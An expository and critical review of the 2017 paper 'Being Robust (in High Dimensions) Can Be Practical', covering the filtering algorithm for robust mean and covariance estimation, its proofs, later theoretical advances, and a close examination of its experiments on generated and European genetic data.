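# "Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical" (Diakonikolas et al., 2017): its proofs, its experiments and later tests

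## The problem: estimating an average when some of the data is corrupted

Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, is the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when part of the data is wrong. For most of its history, it has had good methods for a single measured quantity but poor ones for data with hundreds of measurements per record. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) set out to close that gap for the mean and the covariance matrix, which is the table of variances and covariances of all the measurements.

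Ilias Diakonikolas, Gautam Kamath, Daniel Kane, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart presented their paper in August 2017 at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They write in the abstract that their algorithms "suddenly make high-dimensional robust estimation a realistic possibility". In an extended version under the same title, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) aim for estimators that are "highly practical, provably robust, and work in high-dimensions". They claim less for their experiments on real data, which they call a "proof of concept" for exploratory data analysis, the stage at which an analyst plots and summarises data to see what is in it. They train no machine-learning models.

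### One bad point in one dimension

The measurements 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a mean of 10 and a median, or middle value, of 10. If someone mistypes the 12 as 1,000, the mean jumps to 207.6 while the median stays at 10. If they mistype the 8 as 1,000 instead, the sorted list becomes 9, 10, 11, 12, 1,000 and the median moves to 11. However large the error, one bad entry can shift the median only to a neighbouring value, but it can shift the mean by any amount. An adversary would have to corrupt three of the five entries to move the median arbitrarily far. Statisticians call the smallest corrupted fraction that can make an estimator arbitrarily bad its breakdown point, which is one half for the median. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the sorted data, is a similar substitute for the variance.

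In their survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) show that if a fraction ε of the data from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1 is corrupted, no estimator can guarantee an error much below ε, even with unlimited data. Two Gaussians whose means differ by about ε overlap so much that an adversary can add a little noise to each and produce exactly the same mixture. Nobody who sees only the mixture can tell which mean is the true one. In one dimension the median achieves an error of this order, so the natural goal in many dimensions is an error that depends on ε but not on the number of dimensions.

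### What the adversary may do

The 2017 paper assumes a strong adversary with unlimited computing power. First, n honest points are drawn from the unknown distribution. The adversary inspects all of them, removes about εn, and replaces them with any points it chooses. The algorithm then receives the whole set without being told which points were replaced. The paper lets the number of replacements vary randomly around εn, while the survey caps it at εn. The honest points that remain are called inliers.

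Peter Huber, one of the founders of robust statistics, proposed a weaker model in 1964, in which the data come from a mixture. Loh writes this mixture in lecture slides as (1−ε)F₀ + εH, where F₀ is the distribution of interest and H is any noise distribution. Huber's adversary chooses H without seeing the sample and can only add bad points, not delete good ones.

Deletion alone can bias a sample. Suppose the adversary removes the largest tenth of a sample from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The remaining honest points then average about −0.2, so even an analyst who discarded every planted point would be left with a biased sample. A guarantee against the all-seeing adversary also covers Huber's model, but the reverse is not true.

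Real data rarely has an adversary of this kind. The paper's motivating example is a pool of two medical studies in which one of the two populations does not fit the model. The worst-case assumption is useful because it requires no theory of what the bad points look like. Much of the work on robust principal component analysis (PCA) does require one. PCA projects data onto its few directions of largest variance, and some robust versions tolerate many errors only if the errors are scattered through the table, so that no single record is bad throughout. Others allow whole bad records, but only up to a fraction 1/r, where r is the rank of the clean data, roughly the number of independent directions it occupies. Several of these methods also rely on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, which Diakonikolas and colleagues considered practical at the time only up to about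 a hundred dimensions.

### Why the older estimators fail in many dimensions

Suppose each inlier consists of d = 10,000 independent Gaussian measurements, each with variance 1, and let ε be 0.1. An inlier's squared distance from the true mean is a sum of 10,000 terms that average 1, so nearly every inlier lies at a distance of about √d = 100. If the adversary puts all the planted points at a single spot that exceeds the true mean by 1 in every coordinate, they also lie at distance 100 from the mean.

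Pruning, the obvious defence, discards points that lie too far from a rough centre and averages the rest. It removes wild values but doesn't help here, because the planted points are no farther out than the inliers, and any cut-off that removed them would remove inliers too. The planted tenth shifts the mean by 0.1 in each coordinate, which over 10,000 coordinates adds up to a distance of 0.1 × 100 = 10, whereas the unavoidable error is nearer 0.1. In general, the error from pruning grows like ε√d. Loh notes two related problems with discarding outliers by inspection. Outliers are hard to recognise without a fairly robust initial estimate, and several together can mask one another.

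Another natural estimator, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of each measurement separately. It does worse than the plain mean under the same attack. Each median is off by only about 0.14 in the example, which is as good as one can expect in one dimension, but the adversary can push all 10,000 medians in the unfavourable direction at once, for a combined error of 14. If an analyst then prunes the points farthest from this median, a tight cut-off would discard honest data first, because the planted points are closer to the median (about 86) than the typical inlier is (about 101).

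The geometric median, a subtler attempt, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points, and a computer can find it quickly. Each data point in effect pulls on the estimate with the same force at any distance, so a distant outlier has no extra influence. But the planted points all pull in the same direction, while the inliers surround the mean at distance √d, mostly at right angles to that direction. When the estimate has moved a distance t toward the planted points, the inliers pull it back with an average force of only about t/√(t² + d). The estimate stops moving when this force equals ε/(1−ε), which in the example gives a t of about 11. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, use this balance of forces to prove that the error can grow like ε√d.

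RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, draws a small random subset of the data, computes an estimate from it, and counts how many of the other points fit that estimate. It repeats this many times and keeps the best-scoring estimate, in the hope that at least one subset contains no bad points. In one or two dimensions, a handful of points is enough. In 100 dimensions, even a clean subset of 100 points gives a mean that is off by about 1, and with ε = 0.1 the chance of drawing 100 inliers in a row is roughly one in 38,000. For 400 points, it is less than one in a billion billion. The scoring can also fail, because planted points at the same distance as the inliers can appear to fit just as well.

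None of these methods uses the fact that the planted points in the example stand out along one direction. If we project the data onto the line from the true mean to the planted spot, the inliers fall within a few units of zero and the planted points are at 100. The ordinary median along that line would be off by 0.14, but the direction is hard to find.

The Tukey median deals with this by considering every direction. Any cut through a point leaves some share of the data on its smaller side, and the Tukey median is the point for which the smallest such share is as large as possible. For Gaussian data its error is of order ε whatever the dimension, so the statistical problem has had a solution for decades. But computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves the problem in general without running times that become impractical as it grows. Diakonikolas and Kane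 describe a similar procedure that estimates the mean along a finite grid of directions and combines the answers, but the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the dimension d. At d = 100, even 2 to the power d has 31 digits. Faster approximations exist, but they become less accurate as the dimension rises.

The minimum volume ellipsoid, proposed by Peter Rousseeuw in 1985, is used to estimate spread, while the Tukey median estimates location. The method finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains at least half of the data points and estimates the covariance from its shape. Like the Tukey median, it is provably robust but hard to compute, and Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the shortcuts for computing it work poorly in high dimensions.

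Huber himself complained about this in a 1997 retrospective, which the 2017 paper quotes. He separated algorithms that serve to prove a theorem from ones that people can run on "medium sized regression problems, with a 2000 by 50 matrix or so". The need to run on data of that size seemed to him to rule out all the recent proposals, though a table of 2,000 records with 50 measurements each was not large even in 1997. Huber was writing about regression, which predicts one quantity from others, and not about means and covariances. "Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical" nevertheless takes his remark as a call to action, and the remark fairly describes the trouble with the Tukey median and the ellipsoid.

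### Two papers of 2016

Both the Tukey median and the ellipsoid are hard to compute for the worst possible data set. In 2016, two groups in theoretical computer science independently showed that the estimation problem is easier when the inliers come from a reasonably well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian.

Lai and colleagues first discard or down-weight the farthest points and compute the covariance matrix of the rest. They then split the directions into the half with the largest variance and the half with the smallest. Planted points that shift the mean in some direction also raise the variance in that direction. Since no remaining point is much farther than √d from the centre, the planted points can add only a limited amount to the total variance, so they cannot noticeably raise it in half of the directions at once. The ordinary mean is therefore accurate in the low-variance half.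 The algorithm keeps the mean there and repeats the procedure in the other half until one direction is left, where it uses the median. Each halving contributes an error of order ε, and because these errors are at right angles to one another, the total grows only like ε√log d. For d = 10,000, √log d is about 3, while √d is 100. This estimator, called LRV, is the main competitor in the 2017 experiments.

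Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed the error's dependence on dimension. Given corrupted samples from a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance, their algorithm returns a Gaussian whose total variation distance from the true one is at most a constant times ε log^(3/2)(1/ε). (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) They gave two ways to achieve this bound. The first, the filter, uses directions of suspiciously large variance to find and remove bad points. The second gives each point a weight and finds good weights by convex programming with the ellipsoid method, which is too slow for most practical purposes. The journal version of the paper won the same six authors the Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer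 science, and the citation in EATCS's *The 2026 Gödel Prize* (2026) credits them with resolving a longstanding problem.

The guarantee of Lai and colleagues applies to a wider range of distributions, while that of Diakonikolas and colleagues is stronger for Gaussians, especially when the covariance is unknown. Lai and colleagues had also called their algorithm "practical" before the 2017 paper used the word. They reported that their code for estimating the mean handled 5,000 samples in 500 dimensions within a couple of seconds on a personal laptop. That is 25 times as many numbers as in Huber's table. So by 2016 speed alone was no longer the barrier, at least for the mean. But nobody yet had an algorithm that people could run on data of realistic size and whose error did not grow with dimension.

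Diakonikolas and colleagues name two obstacles that kept their 2016 algorithms from achieving that aim. One was the amount of data required. The first analysis of the filter called for about d³/ε² samples to learn a Gaussian with unknown covariance, although d²/ε² is roughly the least that any method needs. With 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 100 million records when one million should be enough. Storing the 100 million records at ordinary precision would take about 80 gigabytes.

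The other obstacle was that the algorithms could tolerate only a little corruption. In theory, they tolerated a constant fraction that did not shrink as the dimension grew, but this constant was very small, and it was small in practice too. Many steps of the algorithm were designed so conservatively, to avoid discarding uncorrupted points, that when the authors implemented it directly, it removed no outliers in many realistic cases.

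## The filtering algorithm and what is proved about it

Like LRV, the filter relies on planted points raising the variance when they shift the mean. Suppose that a fraction ε of the points are planted and that they shift the mean of the data by δ. Their average must then lie δ/ε from the average of the inliers. This gap adds ε(1−ε)(δ/ε)² = (1−ε)δ²/ε to the variance along the line between the two averages. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 1, the planted points add 9 to a variance that would otherwise be about 1. In the earlier example with 10,000 measurements, where the planted tenth moved the mean by 10, they add 900.

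An analyst can therefore tell whether the planted points do harm without identifying them. A routine calculation finds the direction of largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. If the variance in that direction is barely above 1, the planted points cannot have shifted the mean far in any direction, so the mean is safe to report even if some of them remain. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, likens this condition to the one that defines the Tukey median, but variance is much easier to check in all directions at once.

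The adversary can also delete inliers, so the argument needs a correction. Deleting the largest tenth of a Gaussian sample lowers its variance from 1 to about 0.71, so planted points can add almost 0.3 unnoticed. In general, the variance they can add this way is of order ε log(1/ε), and a useful test must tolerate that much excess. Since a shift of δ in the mean adds δ²/ε to the variance, it can go unnoticed up to about δ = ε√log(1/ε), which is the error in the first theorem below.

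The filter avoids having to search the subsets of (1−ε)n points for one with a small top eigenvalue. With 100 points and ε = 0.1, there are about 17 trillion subsets of that size.

### How the filter works

Diakonikolas and colleagues first discard any points that lie absurdly far from the rest. For inliers with variance 1 in every direction, the filter then works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
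2. Find the top eigenvalue and top eigenvector. If the eigenvalue is at most 1 plus a constant times ε log(1/ε), return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, project every point onto the top eigenvector, which leaves one number per point.
4. Find a distance from the mean beyond which there are many more points than the assumed distribution allows.
5. Remove all points beyond that distance and return to step 1.

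The paper's main text leaves out the 1 in step 2, which would make even clean data fail the test, but the pseudocode in the appendix includes it. The test also requires n to be much larger than d, since otherwise chance alone inflates the top eigenvalue.

For Gaussian data, step 4 looks for a number T such that the fraction of points farther than T + s from the mean exceeds 8 exp(−T²/2) plus a small extra term. The slack s = 3√(ε × excess variance) allows for the planted points' shift of the mean, which the variance argument limits. In the 10,000-dimensional example, s is about 28. The planted points lie 90 from the corrupted mean and the inliers about 10, so a single round removes every planted point and no inliers. An adversary who spreads the planted points over several directions can force more rounds.

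Each round removes more planted points than inliers. At most about 2 exp(−T²/2) of the inliers lie beyond the cut-off, again with a small extra term, while the filter removes points only if more than 8 exp(−T²/2) of all the points lie beyond it. For small ε, then, at most about a quarter of the removed points are inliers. Over all the rounds, the filter can't remove more inliers than there were planted points, and this does no more damage than the adversary's own deletions could.

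A suitable T always exists when the top eigenvalue is too large. If the planted points were scarce enough at every distance to pass the test, together they would add only order ε log(1/ε) to the variance, and the filter would already have stopped. The proof bounds the number of rounds by roughly d, up to logarithmic factors.

### The three theorems

The paper proves three guarantees for versions of this filter. The table omits constant factors, and the sample sizes in its first and third rows also omit powers of logarithms.

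| Quantity | Assumption about the inliers | Samples needed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sub-gaussian, with the identity as covariance matrix | d/ε² | ε√log(1/ε) |
| Mean | Variance at most σ² in every direction | (d/ε) log d | σ√ε |
| Covariance | Gaussian with mean zero | d²/ε² | ε log(1/ε) |

None of the errors depends on the dimension. A sub-gaussian distribution has tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's in every direction. When the covariance matrix is the identity, every measurement has variance 1 and no two are correlated. An analyst who knows the true covariance can rescale the data to meet this condition.

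Diakonikolas and Kane explain why no method can improve on the first two errors by more than a constant factor under the same assumptions. An adversary can make two distributions that satisfy these assumptions look identical, as with two overlapping Gaussians, but their means can be further apart if they differ only far out in the tails. Heavier tails allow a larger gap between the means. For exactly Gaussian data, Kamath cites evidence that no efficient algorithm can match the Tukey median's error of order ε, but the extra factor √log(1/ε) is only about 1.5 at ε = 0.1.

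The second theorem needs a different way to choose the cut-off because it assumes only a bound on the variance. Some inliers may then lie far out, and there is no tail bound that the planted points would violate. With σ = 1, the filter stops once the top eigenvalue is at most 9. Otherwise it draws a random number Z between 0 and 1, with larger values more likely, and removes every point whose distance from the mean along the top eigenvector is at least Z times the largest such distance. A point half as far out as the farthest one is removed with probability 1/4, and a point a tenth as far out with probability 1/100.

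A point's chance of removal is proportional to its squared distance, so the expected number of points removed from each group is proportional to that group's share of the variance. When the top eigenvalue exceeds 9 and ε is small enough, the inliers account for at most a quarter of the variance, so the filter removes on average at least three planted points for every inlier.

An unlucky draw can still remove many inliers. The proof shows that the number of planted points left plus twice the number of inliers lost does not rise on average, and uses this to show that the filter removes at most 9εn inliers with probability at least 5/6. After allowing for an unrepresentative sample, the appendix proves an overall success probability of 2/3, although the theorem in the main text states 9/10.

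A more serious limit is the size of ε. One step of this proof requires 6√ε to be at most 1/2, so the proof as written covers corrupted fractions only up to 1/144, or about 0.7%, while the experiments use 5% and 10%. The other two theorems assume only that ε is "sufficiently small".

The theorem measures error in the covariance after a rescaling that turns the true covariance into the identity. The error is then the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the entries. Assuming mean zero is a minor restriction, because the difference between two independent records has mean zero and twice the covariance. Pairing the records at most doubles the corrupted fraction.

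Each entry of the covariance matrix is the average of a product of two measurements. The covariance can therefore be estimated as a mean, with the d² products as the data, and the same variance argument applies. The variance of a product depends on fourth moments of the measurements, so the filter now tests those. It finds the quadratic polynomial whose variance most exceeds its expected value and removes the points where that polynomial takes extreme values.

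To recognise excess variance, the filter needs the variance that clean data would show. The Gaussian assumption is essential here because a Gaussian's covariance determines its fourth moments. The covariance is unknown, so the filter starts from a corrupted estimate and improves it each round. It also has to handle much larger matrices. For d = 100, the matrix of fourth moments is 10,000 by 10,000 and takes up 800 megabytes at double precision.

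### Why fewer samples are enough

The filter is much the same as in 2016, and the main theoretical advance of 2017 is a proof that fewer samples suffice. The proofs for sub-gaussian means and Gaussian covariances use the randomness of the data only once, to show that the uncorrupted sample was probably a "good set" before the adversary corrupted it. For the mean, a good set has no points extremely far from the true mean, and its mean and covariance are within ε of the true ones. In every direction, the fraction of its points beyond a distance T is also close to the true probability. A larger sample is more likely to be good, so a weaker definition of "good" requires less data.

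The 2016 analysis required close agreement in the tails at every distance. The new definition allows a discrepancy of about ε/T² at distance T, ignoring logarithms. This is enough because if planted points raise the variance by much more than ε, then for some T, the planted points beyond T must make up about ε/T² of the whole dataset. The filter can detect them as long as uncorrupted points beyond T are rarer than that. When T is small, the allowed discrepancy is large enough for a modest sample to meet it. The allowance shrinks as T grows, but uncorrupted points are rarely that far out. The 2016 covariance filter allowed a discrepancy of about ε/d² at every distance, so for d = 100 and T = 25 the new allowance is 16 times as large, again ignoring logarithms.

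For covariance estimation, the tail condition has to hold for all quadratic polynomials at once, and roughly 2^(d²) of them differ appreciably. In the worst case their tails decay only like exp(−T), so a direct argument would again require d³ samples. But decay is this slow only when a single direction dominates the polynomial, and there are far fewer polynomials of that kind, roughly 2^d. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore split each polynomial into about log d pieces according to how many directions each piece involves. Pieces with fewer directions have heavier tails, but there are fewer of them, so treating each size separately reduces the requirement to about d²/ε² samples.

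### From the proof to the program

None of this stops the filter from removing too few points. Suppose that ε is 0.05 and that all the planted points lie 3.5 standard deviations from the true mean in the same direction. They shift the mean by 0.175 and raise the variance to 1.53. The planted points count toward the test only when T is at most about 2.8. For those values of T, the test requires more than 14% of all points to lie beyond the cut-off, but only about 5% do, so the filter removes nothing.

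The program that Diakonikolas and colleagues published uses sharper tests. To estimate the mean, it measures distances from the median of the projected points, because planted points can shift the mean much further than the median. It also replaces the proof's loose bound with 2.5 times the exact probability that a Gaussian exceeds T on one side. In the example just given, this program removes all the planted points and reduces the error from 0.175 to about 0.02.

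But it also removes inliers amounting to about 8% of the data, more than the 5% that was planted, because it cuts at the smallest distance where the count is too high. The loss does little harm, since the cut is nearly symmetric about the true mean. Still, the program does not meet the proof's central guarantee that each round removes more planted points than inliers.

For the covariance, the main term of the tail allowance is C₁ exp(−C₂T). The authors found that no single setting suited all dimensions, so they search for a value of C₂ that makes the filter remove about the expected number of points, a method they call adaptive tail bounding. The program first runs the whole filter with C₂ = 2 and checks whether the fraction of points removed lies between ε/2 and 3ε/2. If not, it changes C₂ and starts again from the original data.

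The paper contradicts itself on the effect of raising C₂. It correctly describes a higher C₂ as a stricter test, but then says that raising C₂ reduces the number of points removed. The published code uses the correct direction, halving C₂ if the filter has removed too many points and doubling it if the filter has removed too few. Once it has values on both sides of the target, it narrows the interval by binary search, and after nine unsuccessful attempts it uses the stricter end. The code also leaves no slack in the eigenvalue test for the covariance, so the filtering depends almost entirely on the tail test.

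The theorems do not cover this tuned version, which depends heavily on the user's value of ε. If the user enters 5%, the search's target is to remove between 2.5% and 7.5% of the data, even if the data is clean. If 10% of the points are actually planted, a search that meets that target leaves at least a quarter of them in place.

### What theory has since improved

The estimators with proven error bounds can be used without knowing ε, with an error bound about three times as large. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, run an estimator repeatedly with smaller and smaller guesses for ε. The estimator's error bound holds for every guess at least as large as the true ε, so the answers for those guesses must agree to within their combined bounds. The method picks the smallest guess whose answer is compatible with the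 answers for all larger ones. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) had already used the same idea for one particular estimator, also increasing the error bound by a factor of three.

The method fails if the variance is also unknown. In an example similar to one from Jain and colleagues, nine tenths of the values are 0 and one tenth are 21. These could be an uncorrupted sample with mean 2.1, or they could all have been 0 before a tenth were corrupted. The method also does not help with the tuned covariance program, which has no proven error bound for comparing answers.

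Later work also raised the fraction of corruption that proofs allow. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) gives the limit for iterative filtering as 1/12, or about 8%. Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector*, reach one half, the same as the median in one dimension. They combine pruning with LRV's step-by-step reduction of the dimension. Their method needs only an upper bound on ε, but it requires at least an approximate covariance matrix. Its error bound has an extra factor of √log d, which they believe is an artefact of the proof.

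*Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) also tolerates corrupted fractions close to one half, but against a weaker adversary who can only move the centres of the Gaussians that generate the corrupted points. The error can then shrink toward zero as the sample grows, which is impossible in the 2017 paper's model, though the required sample size grows exponentially as the target error shrinks.

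Speed has also improved since the original filter, which may have to go through the whole data table in each of many rounds. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) relies on a later result that, if a bound on the variance is known, robust mean estimation takes time proportional to nd up to logarithmic factors, which is about the time needed to read the table once.

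Recent work on estimating the covariance has concentrated on small corrupted fractions. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) states that earlier efficient methods needed about εd² samples if the estimate only had to be accurate in each direction separately, and not in the sum over all entries. It proves better trade-offs between sample size and ε. In *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025) need a sample size nearly proportional to d. Their result applies to a fixed, fairly coarse accuracy and to ε well below 1/√d, which is 1% when d is 10,000.

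New proofs still use the filter. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) adapts it to problems where only directions that involve few measurements matter, and avoids computing the full covariance matrix. Its guarantee holds for ε up to 1/18, or 5.6%, still less than the 10% used in the 2017 experiments on the mean.

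## The authors' experiments on generated and genetic data

The theorems do not cover the tuned program, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Diakonikolas and colleagues ran three on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Two used generated data, so they knew the true mean or covariance, and the third used genetic records to which they added artificial corruption. They focused on accuracy and reported little about speed, saying only that the filter took about as long as competing methods with similar accuracy, and often less time.

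### Estimating a mean in up to 400 dimensions

The first experiment estimates a mean with ε = 0.1 and d between 100 and 400. The sample size is 10d/ε², or 1,000 points per dimension, so the largest dataset has 400,000 points in 400 dimensions. The inliers are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and their true mean is 1 in every coordinate.

The corrupted points form two groups of equal size. In the first group, every coordinate is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second, the first coordinate is 0 or 12, the second is −2 or 0, and all the others are 0. The authors wanted noise that obvious rules for discarding individual points would miss.

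The paper doesn't calculate how far this noise moves the mean, but the calculation is short. In a typical coordinate the first group averages 0.5 and the second is always 0, so together they average 0.25, which is 0.75 below the true mean. Since they make up a tenth of the data, they lower the plain mean by 0.075 in each such coordinate, or a distance of about 0.075√d over d coordinates. With the two unusual coordinates included, the error is about 0.8 at d = 100 and 1.5 at d = 400. The inliers alone would give an error of about 0.03 at any of these dimensions, because the sample size grows in proportion to d.

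At d = 400, the inliers lie about 20 from the true mean, the first group about 14, and the second between 20 and 23, so looking for points far from the true mean would reveal little. But both groups lie on the same side of it. Along the line through the origin and the true mean, the inliers have a standard deviation of 1, while the first group is about 10 units from their centre and the second almost 20. This raises the variance along that line to about 23, compared with 1 for the inliers alone. Even at d = 100 it is about 6. The published program stops filtering only when the largest variance is below about 1.7.

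The plain mean, pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC all had errors that grew with the dimension. LRV did much better, and the filter did better still, with an error that Diakonikolas and colleagues call "almost identical" to that of the inlier mean. Tracing their code by hand suggests that the two errors differ by about a factor of two. The first cut, at about 1.6 standard deviations from the median of the projected points, removes nearly all the corrupted points and about a tenth of the inliers. The corrupted points pull that median slightly toward themselves, so the cut is a little lopsided and the final error should be about 0.07. This is still much smaller than 1.5, and it does not grow with the dimension.

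This error is also smaller than ε, which is roughly the error that a worst-case adversary could force on any estimator. The noise in this experiment removes no data and lies far out along one line. The result therefore shows that the filter copes with noise that defeats simpler methods, but only the proofs cover the worst case.

The noise is also easier to remove than the authors intended. The first group lies closer to the centre than practically any inlier does, so a rule that discards points that are too near as well as those that are too far would catch it. David Rocke had already proposed a similar idea in 1996. His estimator, which Maronna and Yohai (2015) describe in *Robust and efficient estimation of multivariate scatter and location*, gives weight only to points in a shell at about the distance where Gaussian data should lie. By calculation, measuring distances from the coordinate-wise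 median and keeping the middle 95% of those expected from clean data removes about three quarters of the corrupted points at d = 400 and leaves an error of a little over 0.5.

The same rule would remove all of them in the script that Diakonikolas and colleagues released for this experiment. The script places the whole second group at a single point, with first coordinate 12 and second coordinate −2, whereas the paper describes drawing those coordinates at random. At d = 400 that point is about 21.8 from the coordinate-wise median, just outside the range where 95% of inliers fall. The script's own pruning rule has a looser cut-off, so it catches the second group at d = 100 and 150 but misses it from d = 200 onward. Its error should therefore jump from about 0.3 to 1.2 between 150 and 200 dimensions, which is due more to the choice of cut-off than to any general property of pruning.

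### Estimating a covariance matrix in up to 100 dimensions

The second experiment uses ε = 0.05, between 10 and 100 dimensions, and a sample size of 0.5d/ε², or 200 points per dimension. At d = 100 this gives 20,000 points, but the filter's guarantee requires about d²/ε², which is 4 million even without constants and logarithms. Memory limited the sample size because the program stores the product of every pair of measurements for every record, which takes 1.6 GB for 20,000 records and would take 320 GB for 4 million.

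In the first of two designs, the true covariance matrix is the identity and every corrupted point is at zero, the true mean. These points lower every variance by 5%. The filter can find them because it uses quadratic functions of the data, such as squared length. In 100 dimensions, an inlier's squared length averages 100, with a standard deviation of 14, so a squared length of zero is seven standard deviations below average.

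The second design gives the inliers a much larger variance in one direction than in the others. The corrupted points lie at whole-number positions between −100 and 100 along a different, randomly chosen line. At d = 100, they raise the variance along that line from about 2 to about 170. Pruning fails here because it measures each point's distance relative to the covariance matrix of all the data, which the corrupted points have inflated. By calculation, the released pruning script would remove none of the corrupted points at d = 100.

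In high dimensions, the filter's excess error was about 0.0001 in both designs, while LRV's was between 0.1 and 2. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe this as a difference of four orders of magnitude. That is true of the excess error, but the total error matters to an analyst, and it differed far less. With 19,000 inliers in 100 dimensions, chance alone produces an error of about 0.73 in the ordinary covariance matrix. The filter's total error was therefore about 0.73 and LRV's was between about 0.8 and 2.7, or roughly 1.1 to 4 times as large.

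The first design is also a mild test. Corrupted points at zero add an error of 0.05√d, or 0.5 at d = 100. These errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so the total rises from 0.73 to only about 0.85. The uncorrected covariance matrix would therefore have an excess error of about 0.13, near the bottom of LRV's reported range, yet the paper describes it as substantially worse than LRV in both designs. In the second design, the uncorrected matrix has an error of well over 100, so the filter's near-perfect result there is impressive.

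### Recovering a map of Europe

The third experiment starts from a well-known result in genetics. In 2008, John Novembre and colleagues analysed DNA from 1,387 Europeans, measured at about 500,000 positions where people's genomes commonly differ. They used PCA to reduce each person's record to two numbers, then plotted these as points coloured by country of origin. The plot looked like a map of Europe, with Spain and Portugal in one corner and Italy extending in another direction.

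Diakonikolas and colleagues tested whether the map would still appear in corrupted data. They took a version of the data with 20 numbers per person, added noise until it made up a tenth of the total (154 artificial people, according to their script), and rotated all the data at random. Half of the noise's coordinates take the values 0, 1/24 or 2/24 and the other half 2/24 or 3/24, so the artificial people form a compact cloud off to one side. The cloud's centre is about 0.36 from the origin, and the published plots are 0.6 units wide.

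Ordinary PCA no longer produced a recognisable map of Europe from the corrupted data. Pruning, RANSAC and three optimisation-based versions of robust PCA also failed to produce one. The filter and LRV both recovered the map, and the authors thought the filter stretched it somewhat less. They add that nobody can tell for sure which result is better, since there is no ground truth.

They could have measured the match, though. Novembre's study, often called *Genes Mirror Geography*, had already prompted work on this question. *A Quantitative Comparison of the Similarity between Genes and Geography* uses nearly the same sample and a technique called Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and scales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, then measures how well they agree. They could have used it to compare each method's plot with the map, or with the plot from the uncorrupted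 data.

A larger reservation is that the 20 numbers came from a PCA that Novembre's team had run on clean data. In a real study with 154 bad records, those records would already have distorted that PCA before the filter was applied. The random rotation does not change this, because it turns the real and artificial people together and preserves their relative positions. The experiment shows that the filter can clean up a good 20-dimensional summary that was contaminated afterwards, but not that it can produce such a summary from half a million contaminated genetic measurements. The covariance version of the filter already strained a laptop's memory at 100 dimensions, so it could not have been run on all of those measurements.

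The filter also removed real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to the small number of people sampled from these places. Only four came from Turkey, and any robust method might reasonably treat them as outliers in a mostly Western European sample. The tuned program is meant to discard between 5% and 15% of the records, here 77 to 231, so a run that caught every artificial person could also drop 77 real ones and still count as successful. The damage to the map is limited because the authors use the filtered data only to choose the two directions and then plot everyone. But an analyst exploring a new dataset may care most about a small group that differs from the rest, and the filter cannot distinguish such a group from errors.

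### The choice and quality of the rivals

Maronna and Yohai had compared a range of classical robust estimators two years earlier, averaging over 500 generated samples per setting, although Diakonikolas and colleagues write that they knew of no earlier experimental evaluations of robust estimators. Maronna and Yohai included the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which is perhaps the most obvious omission from the 2017 experiments.

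The MCD finds the subset of at least half the points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which roughly means the tightest cloud. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, explain that checking every subset is infeasible, but that a fast approximation has existed since 1999. It starts from d + 1 random points, computes their mean and covariance, keeps the points nearest to that mean as measured using that covariance, and repeats. Each repetition makes the cloud tighter or leaves it unchanged, and the method tries many random starts. A version for MATLAB, the language of the 2017 code, was freely available. The covariance experiment had 200 points per dimension, so the recommended minimum of five was no obstacle.

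How well the MCD would have done depends on the noise. It would have failed to remove corrupted points at zero, because it selects the tightest subset of the data and those points make a subset tighter. It had a fair chance in the second covariance design. At d = 100 and ε = 0.05, about one random start in 180 contains no corrupted points, so several hundred starts would usually include a clean one. In the genetic experiment, which has 20 dimensions, about one start in nine is clean and the corrupted points form a compact cloud away from most of the data, so the MCD might well have recovered the map too.

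The evidence on the MCD in high dimensions is generally discouraging. Maronna and Yohai cite findings that its worst error under contamination rises rapidly with the dimension. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) reports simulations on heavy-tailed data with 100 and 200 dimensions, in which the MCD's accuracy depended strongly on both the dimension and ε. *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) describes the MCD's largest possible bias as still mostly unknown. The filter may outperform the MCD, but the 2017 paper doesn't compare them.

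*Generative Adversarial Nets for Robust Scatter Estimation* (2019) shows how much the choice of noise can matter. It compares LRV with the minimum volume ellipsoid in 100 dimensions with ε = 0.2. When the corrupted points came from a Gaussian centred away from the inliers, the ellipsoid's average error was 0.15 and LRV's was 0.64. When all the corrupted points sat at the centre of that Gaussian, LRV's error was again 0.64, but the ellipsoid's was 82. Testing only the first kind of noise would have favoured the ellipsoid. The 2017 authors say they tried many kinds of noise and saw the same pattern each time, which is reassuring, but they show results for only three in the generated data.

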